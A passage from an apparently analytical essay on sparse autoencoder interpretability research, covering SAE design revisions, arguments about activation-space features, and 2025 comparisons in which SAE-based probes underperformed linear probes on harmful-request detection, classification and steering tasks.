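| ReLU | 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 |
| ReLU after subtracting 0.4 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4 | 1.0, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0.8, 0 |
| TopK with $k = 1$ | 1.0, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0, 0 |

A plain ReLU can remove the interference only by lowering the real values too. JumpReLU avoids this, and a Gated SAE whose two parts share their detector directions is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE. TopK also leaves the values it keeps unchanged, but it drops real features when more than $k$ are present. BatchTopK, a later version, applies the limit to the average over a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

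The L1 penalty seems to have caused other problems besides shrinkage. The OpenAI researchers took trained SAEs, fixed which latents were active on each input, and searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs the values rose on average, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. But even with the best values, the ReLU SAEs reconstructed worse than the TopK ones, so the penalty had probably also led to worse directions or a worse choice of active latents.

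These replacements improved reconstruction without making latents much easier to understand. Blinded raters found Gated and older SAEs about equally interpretable, and a similar comparison of JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs also showed little difference. The changes protected the idea that a sum of a few directions describes an activation vector well. Poor reconstruction had counted against that idea, but researchers could now attribute some of the error to the penalty.

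JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found fewer than 80 of these in a dictionary of 131,072 latents (under 0.06%), and they tended to be harder to interpret. They suggested changing the loss to discourage such latents. This change would make sense if the latents are faults in the SAE, but if the network does use some features on many tokens, it would hide evidence against the claim that features are sparse.

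### Larger dictionaries

Reconstruction errors could also mean that a dictionary is too small. Making it larger is difficult because many latents in a large SAE stop firing, or "die," during training. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were still alive after training. In OpenAI's experiments, up to 90% died without preventive measures. The researchers initialized each latent's detector to point in its decoder direction, and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. With these changes, only 7% of latents died in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activity.

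The OpenAI researchers fitted a formula for how the error depends on the number of latents and on $k$. According to the formula, a dictionary with 32 active latents leaves about 42% of the variance unexplained if it has 131,072 latents in total, and 30% if it has 16 million. An infinitely large dictionary would still leave about 20%, and allowing 256 active latents lowers this floor only to about 17%. The researchers suggested that the vectors may contain other kinds of structure, or noise. Larger GPT-4-style models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so a dictionary that is big enough for one model may be too small for a larger one.

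Larger dictionaries did better on most of OpenAI's quality tests. But Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, noted that standard SAEs often get worse at practical tasks as their dictionaries grow. They blamed the training objective, which encourages feature splitting and absorption in large dictionaries.

In their solution, the Matryoshka SAE, each of the nested dictionaries has to reconstruct the activation vector by itself. Let $\hat{x}_m$ be the reconstruction that uses only the first $m$ latents. The loss adds up the errors for several values of $m$:

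$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

(The full version also has a term that revives dead latents.) In the example where "short" had the activation vector $p + c$, an ordinary SAE benefited from silencing its general latent for "starts with S". Suppose this latent comes first in a Matryoshka SAE and is the only latent in one of the nested dictionaries. If the latent stays silent on "short", that dictionary returns zero and has a squared error of 2. If it fires at strength 1, the error falls to 1. Absorption would still leave one fewer latent active in the full dictionary, but it now increases the error in the small one.

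Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with nested dictionaries starting at 2,048 latents. With an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed only one latent for each first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE spread the information over three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance, 70% instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Its performance on almost all measures held steady or improved as the dictionary grew.

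The Matryoshka design protects the idea that sparsity leads to latents with one meaning by treating absorption as a fault of a particular objective. The fall in absorption is strong evidence that the objective is at least partly the cause. But the nested dictionaries add a new assumption that a few general latents can roughly describe the vector by themselves. A latent is placed early if it greatly reduces the reconstruction error, which a specific feature could also do if it is strong or common enough.

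According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka training does not guarantee that the same useful latents will appear in every training run or at every level of sparsity. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights increased the fraction of latents common to three runs on Pythia-70M. It also roughly doubled the steering success rate, while average interpretability scores barely changed.

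### Chat and specialised text

An SAE can only learn from the activation vectors it receives, and these depend on the text run through the network. Bussmann and colleagues used 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. A feature that is active on one token in ten million would appear only about 50 times in that sample. Devoting a latent to it would hardly reduce the loss, even if the feature is very important in a particular field. If the same feature were active on one token in 10,000 in a specialised collection of the same size, it would appear 50,000 times.

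Researchers can respond to a missing feature by training on text where it is common, such as medical writing or conversations with a chatbot. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues for SAEs that each cover one domain. Shu and colleagues classify specialised SAEs as a change of training strategy, since the basic architecture stays the same. Changing the training data protects the assumption that the network has the feature and that an SAE could find it, although in later comparisons SAEs trained on new data still did worse than linear probes.

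*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, reports that an SAE's latents depend heavily on its training data. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle would explain this, because each dictionary would contain mainly features common in its own text. But some latents may describe patterns in the text that the network doesn't use. A dictionary alone does not show which latents these are, so it is harder to read as a description of the network.

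### Where to take the activation vectors from

In their autumn 2023 papers, Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual stream, while Bricken and colleagues worked on MLP neurons. Later researchers also trained SAEs on the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, and the advantages of Gated and JumpReLU SAEs carried over to these sites. OpenAI's researchers chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 because they expected it to contain many features without being too specialised in predicting the next token.

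An SAE on one layer produces a separate dictionary for that layer, and nothing in it indicates how the network computed a feature or what later layers do with it. Researchers have changed the design in several ways to address this:

- A layer-group SAE covers several neighbouring layers with one dictionary.
- A crosscoder learns latents that reconstruct the activation vectors of several layers together.
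- A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so its latents describe what the block does.
- An end-to-end SAE trains on how much the reconstruction changes the network's final predictions.

All of these keep a sparse list of latents and a dictionary of directions. Transcoders and end-to-end SAEs change more than the others, because reconstructing a single activation vector is no longer the only goal.

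The choice of site also affects the argument for using a dictionary. The evidence for interpretable neurons counts against SAEs trained on MLP neurons but not against those trained on the residual stream, so a researcher who moves from one to the other needs a different justification for the same method.

### What each encoder assumes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each encoder design can isolate only concepts arranged in a certain way, so switching designs can reveal some concepts and hide others.

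Their argument concerns the set of activation vectors on which a latent is active. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a latent with detector $w$ fires when $w \cdot x$ exceeds some threshold. The boundary is a flat surface, so the latent can single out a concept only if the concept is linearly separable, meaning that a flat surface can separate it from everything else. In a TopK SAE, a latent fires when its detector's value is among the $k$ largest. If the encoder has no bias, doubling a vector doubles every detector's value and leaves the same latents active, so whether a latent fires depends on the vector's direction and not its length. TopK also uses the same number of latents on every input, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

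Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, treating each cluster as a concept. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents that identified a separable cluster with a perfect F1 score of 1. On a cluster closer to the origin that no straight line could separate from the others, their scores never rose above about 0.5. In another test, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adjusted the number of active latents.

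Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close an activation vector lies to learned reference points. It scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. It also had the most selective latents for each of ten image classes in a vision model's representations. They do not claim that SpaDE is always the best choice, since it assumes that distance separates concepts.

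These experiments show that encoders are not interchangeable, but they are weaker evidence about language models. The concepts in the tests are mutually exclusive, like image classes, so each latent should match a cluster. The SAE programme instead assumes that many features are active together and add up, so each latent should match one component of a sum. The separability problem would be serious for SAEs if features in language models also formed clusters, as the days of the week may.

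SpaDE also departs from the usual decoder. Its latents are never negative and always sum to one, so each reconstruction is a weighted average of points in the dictionary. When a feature becomes twice as strong, an ordinary SAE can double its latent and leave the others alone, but in SpaDE raising one latent means lowering others. Individual latents no longer fit Olah's version of linearity, in which the network represents a more intense feature by scaling up its direction. So SpaDE also affects additive decomposition, which is in the hard core, even though it looks like only a new encoder.

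### Picking latents one at a time

Another assumption is that feature directions are close to perpendicular. An SAE computes all its latents in one step, which exposes each detector to interference from features with similar directions. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that the mathematical guarantees for recovering a sparse code in one step depend on this assumption. Related features may well have similar directions, so the assumption could lead an SAE to learn the wrong directions.

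Their alternative uses matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing. It finds the direction that best matches the vector, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. In the earlier example, a token with Arabic script at strength 2 and DNA at strength 1 had the vector $(1.4, 0.8)$, and the first encoder missed the DNA. Matching pursuit first picks Arabic script at strength 1.4, leaving $(0, 0.8)$. The DNA direction scores highest on this remainder, at 0.64. The next two steps add 0.38 to Arabic script and 0.23 to DNA, and the totals approach the correct values of 2 and 1 with more steps.

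Costa and colleagues trained a matching-pursuit SAE on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It reconstructed the images better than four one-step designs at every level of sparsity they tried. When each image could use ten latents, its error kept falling as the dictionary grew, while the other designs stopped improving. The directions in its dictionary were more similar to one another, but the ones it used on any single image overlapped less. The first latent it selected tended to resemble a whole digit, and later ones added individual pen strokes.

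Pixels differ greatly from the activations of a language model. Engels, Smith and Tegmark had already replaced the encoder with a search in SAEs trained on a language model, and the persistent error had hardly changed. However, they kept the existing dictionaries, which may suit the one-step encoders they were trained with. Costa and colleagues trained the dictionary together with the search, so it could learn different directions.

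Google DeepMind's interpretability team also tested dictionaries separately from their encoders in a 2024 progress update. They discarded the trained encoders and searched for the latents on each input instead. Dictionaries from SAEs with many active latents were better than those from SAEs with few, even when the search could use only a few latents. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that an SAE learns the wrong directions when the limit on active latents is too low.

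Matching pursuit drops fewer assumptions than SpaDE does. It still represents activations as sums of directions and encourages the use of few latents. It drops only the assumption that one pass is enough to find those latents.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

These changes leave open whether activation vectors contain the information needed to find a network's features. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that they often do not. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in a set of vectors, from features of the model, which the network uses in its computations. A method applied to one layer in isolation is likely to find features of the activations.

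An SAE's ordinary loss depends only on the activation vectors. Suppose two networks are identical up to some layer and differ afterwards. The later layers of one use colour and shape separately, while those of the other have a separate circuit for each combination, such as red squares. Both networks produce the same vectors at that layer, so the same training procedure gives the same dictionary. If each network's features are the variables its later layers use, the dictionary must be wrong for at least one of them. No penalty, dictionary size or choice of text can fix this, because the missing information is in the later layers.

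The post describes other ways the two kinds of feature can come apart:

- The data may contain a pattern the network ignores. If a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats them as unrelated, the curve will still show up in its activations.
- The network may divide a pattern differently. An SAE might cover a curve evenly with 500 latents, while the network uses 100 directions and places most of them where small differences matter.
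- Some directions may be by-products of a calculation. Ten neurons can together approximate $x^2$, and the next layer may read only the one combination that gives the answer. An SAE trained on the ten neurons has no particular reason to find that combination.

Real networks are less arbitrary than the pair in the thought experiment. Training adjusts the earlier and later layers together, so how a layer arranges its vectors probably carries some information about how later layers read them. The argument therefore shows that activations can't guarantee the right answer, but not how often they lead to a wrong one. The post says that the argument is not conclusive and points to the word "may" in its title.

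Readers suggested testing latents by intervening on them. One reply was that a direction close to the true feature would often pass such a test. Intervention can therefore reveal a latent that has no effect on the network, but it is less useful for showing that the dictionary's features match the network's.

Another reader questioned whether that division matters, since the latents "red square" and "red circle" together carry the information that something is red, and a person can understand both. On this view, an SAE translates the network's activity into human concepts, and the translation can be useful without being literal. A defender of the post answered that the same argument would justify using individual neurons, which preserve all of the information with no reconstruction error. The reader replied that neurons are much harder to understand. The disagreement is partly about what an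 SAE is for. A useful translation is enough to learn what information is present, but not to trace how the network computes its answer.

Transcoders, crosscoders and end-to-end SAEs add some of the missing information but don't remove the problem entirely. If an MLP block only rotates a curve that the network ignores, a crosscoder trained on the vectors before and after the block will still find latents for the curve. End-to-end training also means that a latent's effect on the network's predictions is no longer the independent evidence it was for Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent.

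Apollo Research was already trying to decompose the network's weights instead. This would address the objection more directly, since the weights determine how each layer uses the vectors it receives. But a reader pointed out that weights do not show what a concept means. The same weights could distinguish A from B in a harmless setting or a dangerous one, and researchers would need the data to tell which.

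Researchers have freely moved SAEs between layers and sites, so the choice of site belongs in the protective belt. The assumption that activation vectors are the right thing to decompose more plausibly belongs in the hard core. Both founding papers relied on it, and researchers kept it through every change to the penalty, dictionary, data and site, including the move to transcoders, whose inputs and outputs are still activation vectors. Someone who decomposed only weights would no longer be training SAEs. The assumption was missing from the list of commitments because it needed no defense in the founding papers, and for several years few researchers treated it as something they could change.

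## Poor results on practical tasks and what they count against

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers had mostly judged SAEs by reconstruction error, sparsity and how well labels predicted the latents' activations. But if SAEs recover the concepts that a network uses, they should also help people detect or control those concepts. In early 2025 three groups tested how much SAEs helped by comparing them with ordinary methods on practical tasks, and the ordinary methods did better in all three comparisons.

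### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind picked a task on which they expected SAEs to have an advantage. They trained classifiers to detect harmful user requests from the activation vectors of the chat model Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on kinds of prompt that were missing from the training data. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation vector, so it can pick up accidental patterns. The team thought that a sparse probe, which uses only a few SAE latents, would be more likely to rely on the relevant concepts and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

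The training data had 4,046 examples, drawn from a standard set of harmful requests and a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team wrapped some requests in jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying. They also turned some harmful-looking requests into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the request. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other sources and used other jailbreaks and other harmless tasks.

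The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Linear probes scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit the training examples. About 20 latents together could, and they also handled new prompts of the familiar kinds, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

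The team then tried to improve the SAEs' results. The public SAEs for this model had not been trained on conversations in which the model itself wrote the replies, so they might have lacked features specific to chat. Training the existing SAEs further on such conversations closed about half the gap, and training new ones from scratch did about as well. The team also reset some latents to free them for chat features, added the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's data, and tried two ways of choosing latents for the probe, but none of these changes made a clear difference.

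In another test, they trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original vectors. AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with an SAE whose training included chat data. The reconstructions had lost information about harmful intent, and this mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and similar clues, which probably also helped the linear probes that outperformed the SAEs.

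### More than a hundred classification tasks

A single task may not be representative. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each posing a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each dataset, they found the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and used them to train a logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe. They compared these SAE probes with five methods that used the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

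With so many probes to choose from, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method for each dataset by its score on separate validation data, as a practitioner would, both with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

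They had expected SAEs to help more where learning is difficult, because a probe with a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to learn the wrong pattern. They tried as few as two training examples, class splits as uneven as 5% to 95%, and wrong labels on up to half the examples. They also tested probes on data that differed from the training data. SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of these conditions.

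An accurate label can mislead when the latent's meaning is narrower than the task requires. One latent for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 at detecting it in English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

Several early successes shrank when the researchers improved the baselines. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation across all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes outperformed the baseline probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline probes used only the last token. When they also used every token, the share fell to 8.7%.

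Researchers also used latents to find faults in two datasets. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences that a grammar dataset had labelled as correct. Another led the researchers to notice that AI-written texts in a dataset ended with a full stop more often than human ones. Logistic regression also revealed both faults, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled grammar examples. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels added that SAEs had made finding these faults much easier, since public tools already label the latents. They also suspected that logistic regression would miss a misleading pattern that was only the second or third strongest in the data.

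### Detecting and steering with 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested control as well as detection. It used 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to represent it. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and methods that needed labelled examples received 144 per concept.

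For steering, each method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
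| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

(Difference in means uses the average activation vector on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.)

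As the two SAE rows show, using labelled examples to choose the latent raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to the best method. Most of the shortfall therefore came from poor automatic labels, and the dictionaries usually contained a latent that detected the concept fairly well. Wu and colleagues also attributed part of the poor result to these labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. However, word counts did almost as well as the better-chosen latents, so much of this detection task may not have required a language model's internal concepts.

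Steering gave a different ranking. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than SAE latents did. One possible reason is that the vector that reads a feature can differ from the direction that stores it. Suppose two features have directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. To read the first without interference from the second, a probe needs the vector $r_1 = (1, -0.75)$, since $r_1 \cdot d_1 = 1$ and $r_1 \cdot d_2 = 0$. If a researcher steers along $r_1$ far enough to raise the first feature by 1, the vector changes by

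$$(0.64, -0.48) = d_1 - 0.6\,d_2,$$

so the second feature falls by 0.6. A good probe can thus make a poor steering vector. Decoder directions are supposed to avoid this problem, and here they did a little better than the probe, but difference in means did better still.

### A rebuttal on steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reported that SAEs can beat simple baselines if researchers choose and label the latents differently. They used SAEs at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 latents, of which 10 or 11 were active on an average token. Their labels came from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each latent predicted each tag, based on the share of tokens on which the latent fired. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents that had little effect on the model's output, and kept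 the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each forum.

With labels from several of the forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in Wu and colleagues' experiment, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model and SAE latents scored between 0.14 and 0.19. Prompting still did better. Leaving out the check on the latent's effect on the output made little difference, and SAEs with more active latents steered about as well.

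The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs. Wu and colleagues measured LoRA on their own list of concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tested tags they had selected because a latent matched them. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests these concepts were easier. Easier concepts probably don't explain the whole gain, because SAEs also nearly caught up with prompting in how well they conveyed the concept.

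The experiment shows that SAEs contain some latents that steer well and that their earlier labels made them hard to find, but not that an SAE has such a latent for every concept a user needs. Shi and colleagues describe another example of a strong latent, from an Anthropic update of November 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added harmful intent to the prompts. Suppressing one refusal latent raised accuracy back to 93%. The update reports no systematic measurement of what else this changed.

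### The failed prediction as an argument

Let $C$ stand for the hard core (linear features, superposition, and sparsity as a route to single meanings). Let $B$ stand for the belt, here the assumption that these particular SAEs were good enough, with suitable sizes, penalties, training data and layers. Let $U$ be the usefulness assumption, and $O$ the prediction that classifiers built on latents will beat simpler ones. Then

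$$(C \land B \land U) \Rightarrow O.$$

Since $O$ turned out false, at least one of $C$, $B$ and $U$ is false. For classification, $U$ combines two assumptions about tasks and learning. The first is that the concept a researcher wants to detect depends on only a few of the network's features. The second is that a classifier restricted to those features will generalise better than one that sees the whole activation vector. The core could be true even if both assumptions were false.

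### What the winning probes say about the core

The winning linear probes rely on linear readability, which is part of the hard core, so their success supports that claim. The best evidence is the score of 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, because a direction fitted to accidents of the training data would not have kept working. The perfect training score is much weaker evidence, because a linear probe with 3,584 weights, one for each number in Gemma 2 9B's activation vectors, can fit almost any labelling of 4,046 examples.

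The claim that features are linearly readable may not apply to harmful intent, which might not be a feature. If a network has separate readable features for violence, deceit and illegality, any weighted sum of them is readable too, and a probe can find that sum even if no part of the network uses it. The probe's success therefore shows that information about harmful intent is present in linear form, but not that the network has a feature for it.

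The results count slightly more against additive decomposition, which only the SAEs need. In the test on reconstructions, a linear probe could recover information from the original vectors that it could not recover from the reconstructions, so the missing information was linear. Larger or better dictionaries could in principle have captured it. This is better evidence that the dictionaries were incomplete than that no sum of directions could describe the representation.

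None of the three comparisons tested superposition. A test would have to show how many features a layer represents and whether their directions overlap, and a classifier's score measures neither. Shi and colleagues make the same point about negative results in general, which mostly concern how features are recovered or how that method is evaluated. For example, absorption can make a latent unreliable even when all the feature directions are perpendicular. An SAE can therefore perform worse than a probe whether or not the network uses superposition.

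The evidence on sparsity is mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with more active latents made better probes, while dictionary size hardly mattered. This fits the suspicion that many SAEs allow too few active latents, which would be a poorly chosen setting. The "living room" latent is harder to classify. It had one meaning, as the core predicts, but the core includes no claim that a latent's meaning will be general enough to be useful.

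### Faults in the SAEs

A poor result on Gemma 2 could mean that the core is false or that the SAE is poor, and nobody knows the model's true features well enough to tell which. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activation vectors for which the core is true by construction. Each 768-dimensional vector is a sum of about 34 feature directions, drawn from a set of 16,384. Some features occur only alongside more general ones, and others tend to occur together.

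They trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents each, and treated every latent as a classifier for the feature it matched best. The best kind, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. SAEs can therefore perform worse than linear probes even when features are linear, sparse and in superposition, so their worse performance on real models does not prove that the hard core is false.

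Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs. This must be right for their artificial data, but in a language model the same faults may coexist with a mistaken theory of features. The artificial data contain no curved features or other structure that the researchers did not think to include. The researchers also deliberately made the dictionaries smaller than the number of features, because they assume the same is true for real models.

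Other evidence also counts against the belt. Extra training on chat data halved the gap in the harmful-request task, and better-chosen latents closed most of the gap in AxBench's detection test. Shi and colleagues describe another experiment on artificial data in which some latents had the right decoder direction but did not activate when the feature was present. A researcher who compared only directions would count such a latent as a success, even though it could not detect the feature.

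Revisions to SAE design have helped much less on classification. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, from the ReLU SAE of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), another new design beat older ones clearly on SAEBench's classification tests but only marginally on the 113 datasets.

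The poor results may be partly due to researchers optimising for reconstruction, which had been the main evidence that new designs were an improvement. In the artificial data, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the vectors best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, those SAEs reconstructed the vectors better, but their latents matched the features even less well. In Lakatos's terms, the repairs dealt with the faults that had prompted them, such as shrinkage and absorption, but brought little success on the task by which SAEs were now judged.

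### Whether a perfect SAE would have won

The usefulness assumption was challenged as soon as the DeepMind team published its post. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, wrote that a complete and crisp decomposition should have worked better than the SAEs did. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, answered that the experiment did not really test SAEs. He expected that probes on a few latents might generalise no better than ordinary probes even if the SAE had decomposed the activation vectors perfectly. He thought the experiment tested a claim about classification, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, and he had never found the case for that claim strong.

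Nanda replied that he would have been content if SAEs had come a close second. He thought the size of the gap implied that they had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs were bad. This is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to use SAEs, but it concedes a good deal to Marks, because if the first explanation is correct, the result doesn't count against the core or the SAEs.

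A reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post listed ways an ideal SAE could do worse than a baseline. The model might not represent the concept linearly at the chosen layer, or at any layer, while a baseline could still combine loosely related features to get an answer. Or the concept might depend on many features at once.

A calculation shows how much the last possibility could matter. Suppose 100 independent, equally important features decide a label, which is "yes" if their sum is above average. The sum of any 16 of them has a correlation of $\sqrt{16/100} = 0.4$ with the full sum, so a probe restricted to those 16 gives the right label only about 63% of the time, even with a flawless dictionary. A probe on the whole vector could be almost perfect. The sparse probe's accuracy would recover with 128 latents, so the limit on latents cannot explain every loss in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments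 unless some concepts depend on even more features.

Another reader of the DeepMind post suggested that the model might represent a concept of harmful intent that is close, but not identical, to the one in the datasets. An SAE that found the model's concept would have worked as intended but would still score lower than a probe trained on the datasets' labels. The reader proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. This would be a fairer test of whether latents correspond to variables the network uses, though a probe trained directly on refusals would still be a strong competitor.

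The DeepMind team had come to share some of these doubts. They listed four possible explanations and guessed that several were at work:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts.
- The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly.
- The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions.
- Accidental patterns may have latents that are just as good as those for the real signal.

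Accidental patterns may have good latents of their own, and this possibility undermines the original reason for expecting SAEs to do better. A perfect dictionary would include a latent for question marks. If question marks separate the two classes in the training data, a sparse probe would likely use that latent. Sparsity limits how many patterns a probe can rely on, but it doesn't favor the right patterns over accidental ones.

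Marks thought a fair test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had already done this with a classifier that predicted people's professions. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. A person read descriptions of the 67 latents that mattered most in Pythia-70M and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. According to Shi and colleagues, accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. In Gemma 2 2B it rose from 18.2% to 50.0%. Switching off random latents had almost no effect.

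Here the latents did something an ordinary probe could do only with extra labelled data that separated gender from profession. But a simpler method, deleting gendered words from the texts, also worked well, which Marks took as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought.

The poor results therefore count mainly against $B$ and $U$. The SAEs had faults that would have hurt their performance even if the core were true, and a faultless SAE might also have lost. We cannot determine more exactly how much each assumption is at fault, because nobody has a faultless SAE to test. Dictionaries also vary between training runs, which is further evidence against $B$. SAEs find clearly labeled latents even in random networks, so a plausible label does not guarantee a useful latent.

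### A standard that came later

Smith and colleagues called their own results disheartening but not sufficient reason to change direction. They changed priorities because of those results together with other groups' failures at classification, steering and removing dangerous knowledge from models, and known defects such as absorption and latents that fail to fire when they should. The few clear successes were in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in code). Nanda argued that if SAEs were a great advance, good uses should not be so hard to find.

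The last reason was that interpretability researchers had invested heavily in SAEs in the hope that they would transform the field, and the team now thought that unlikely. The team kept SAEs as a tool and said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the main defects. They also recommended that others study those defects and spend less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

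This reasoning makes usefulness a condition for large investment, without requiring the theory of features to be false. The founding papers of 2023 had argued from reconstruction, interpretability and interventions, and practical comparisons became important only later. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were eventually going to help with something as ambitious as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. Kantamneni and Engels called practical applications the main way to learn from the real world whether a technique works, but acknowledged that many scientific advances took years to prove useful.

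This standard came partly from SAE researchers themselves. Nanda co-authored both the DeepMind post and the paper on the 113 datasets, and Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they had wanted SAEs to win. Many researchers had hoped that SAEs would lead to "enumerative safety", in which people list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. Marks accepted that anyone who had joined for that reason had a lot to reconsider. He had less to reconsider himself, because he had always expected that if interpretability was going to be useful at all, rough, partial interpretations would be useful.

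Marks also questioned whether every poor result should count against SAEs. He argued that if an ordinary classifier solves a task well, the task has less need for interpretability of any kind. On this view, the near-perfect probe for harmful requests was evidence against using interpretability to build classifiers, but showed little about how SAEs compare with other ways of interpreting a network.

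The usefulness assumption belongs outside the hard core because it was not a founding premise and researchers have dropped it while continuing the programme. Peng and colleagues' atomic theory, for example, predicts which latents reappear in larger dictionaries, and those predictions could come true even if no SAE ever beats a linear probe. But giving up the assumption weakens the programme more than replacing the L1 penalty did. Lakatos wanted programmes to make new and risky predictions, and the expectation that sparse probes would cope better with unfamiliar prompts was one. Its failure counts against calling the programme progressive in 2025, whichever premise was wrong.

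## What remains when a commitment is given up

One test of whether a commitment belonged to the hard core was whether researchers would say that dropping it meant leaving the programme, but applying this test took guesswork. Since 2024, some researchers have dropped much more than the usefulness assumption, and what they did next is better evidence. Some kept using SAEs but stopped treating latents as the network's own variables. Others kept reconstructing activation vectors but replaced the dictionary with English text. A third group kept sparse sums but applied them to the network's weights.

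### SAEs without realism

A realist about SAEs thinks a good enough dictionary would list variables the network itself uses, while an instrumentalist thinks only that a dictionary can be a helpful description. In 2024 Lewis Smith, who later led Google DeepMind's tests on harmful requests, wrote an essay against an ambitious form of realism that he called the strong feature hypothesis.

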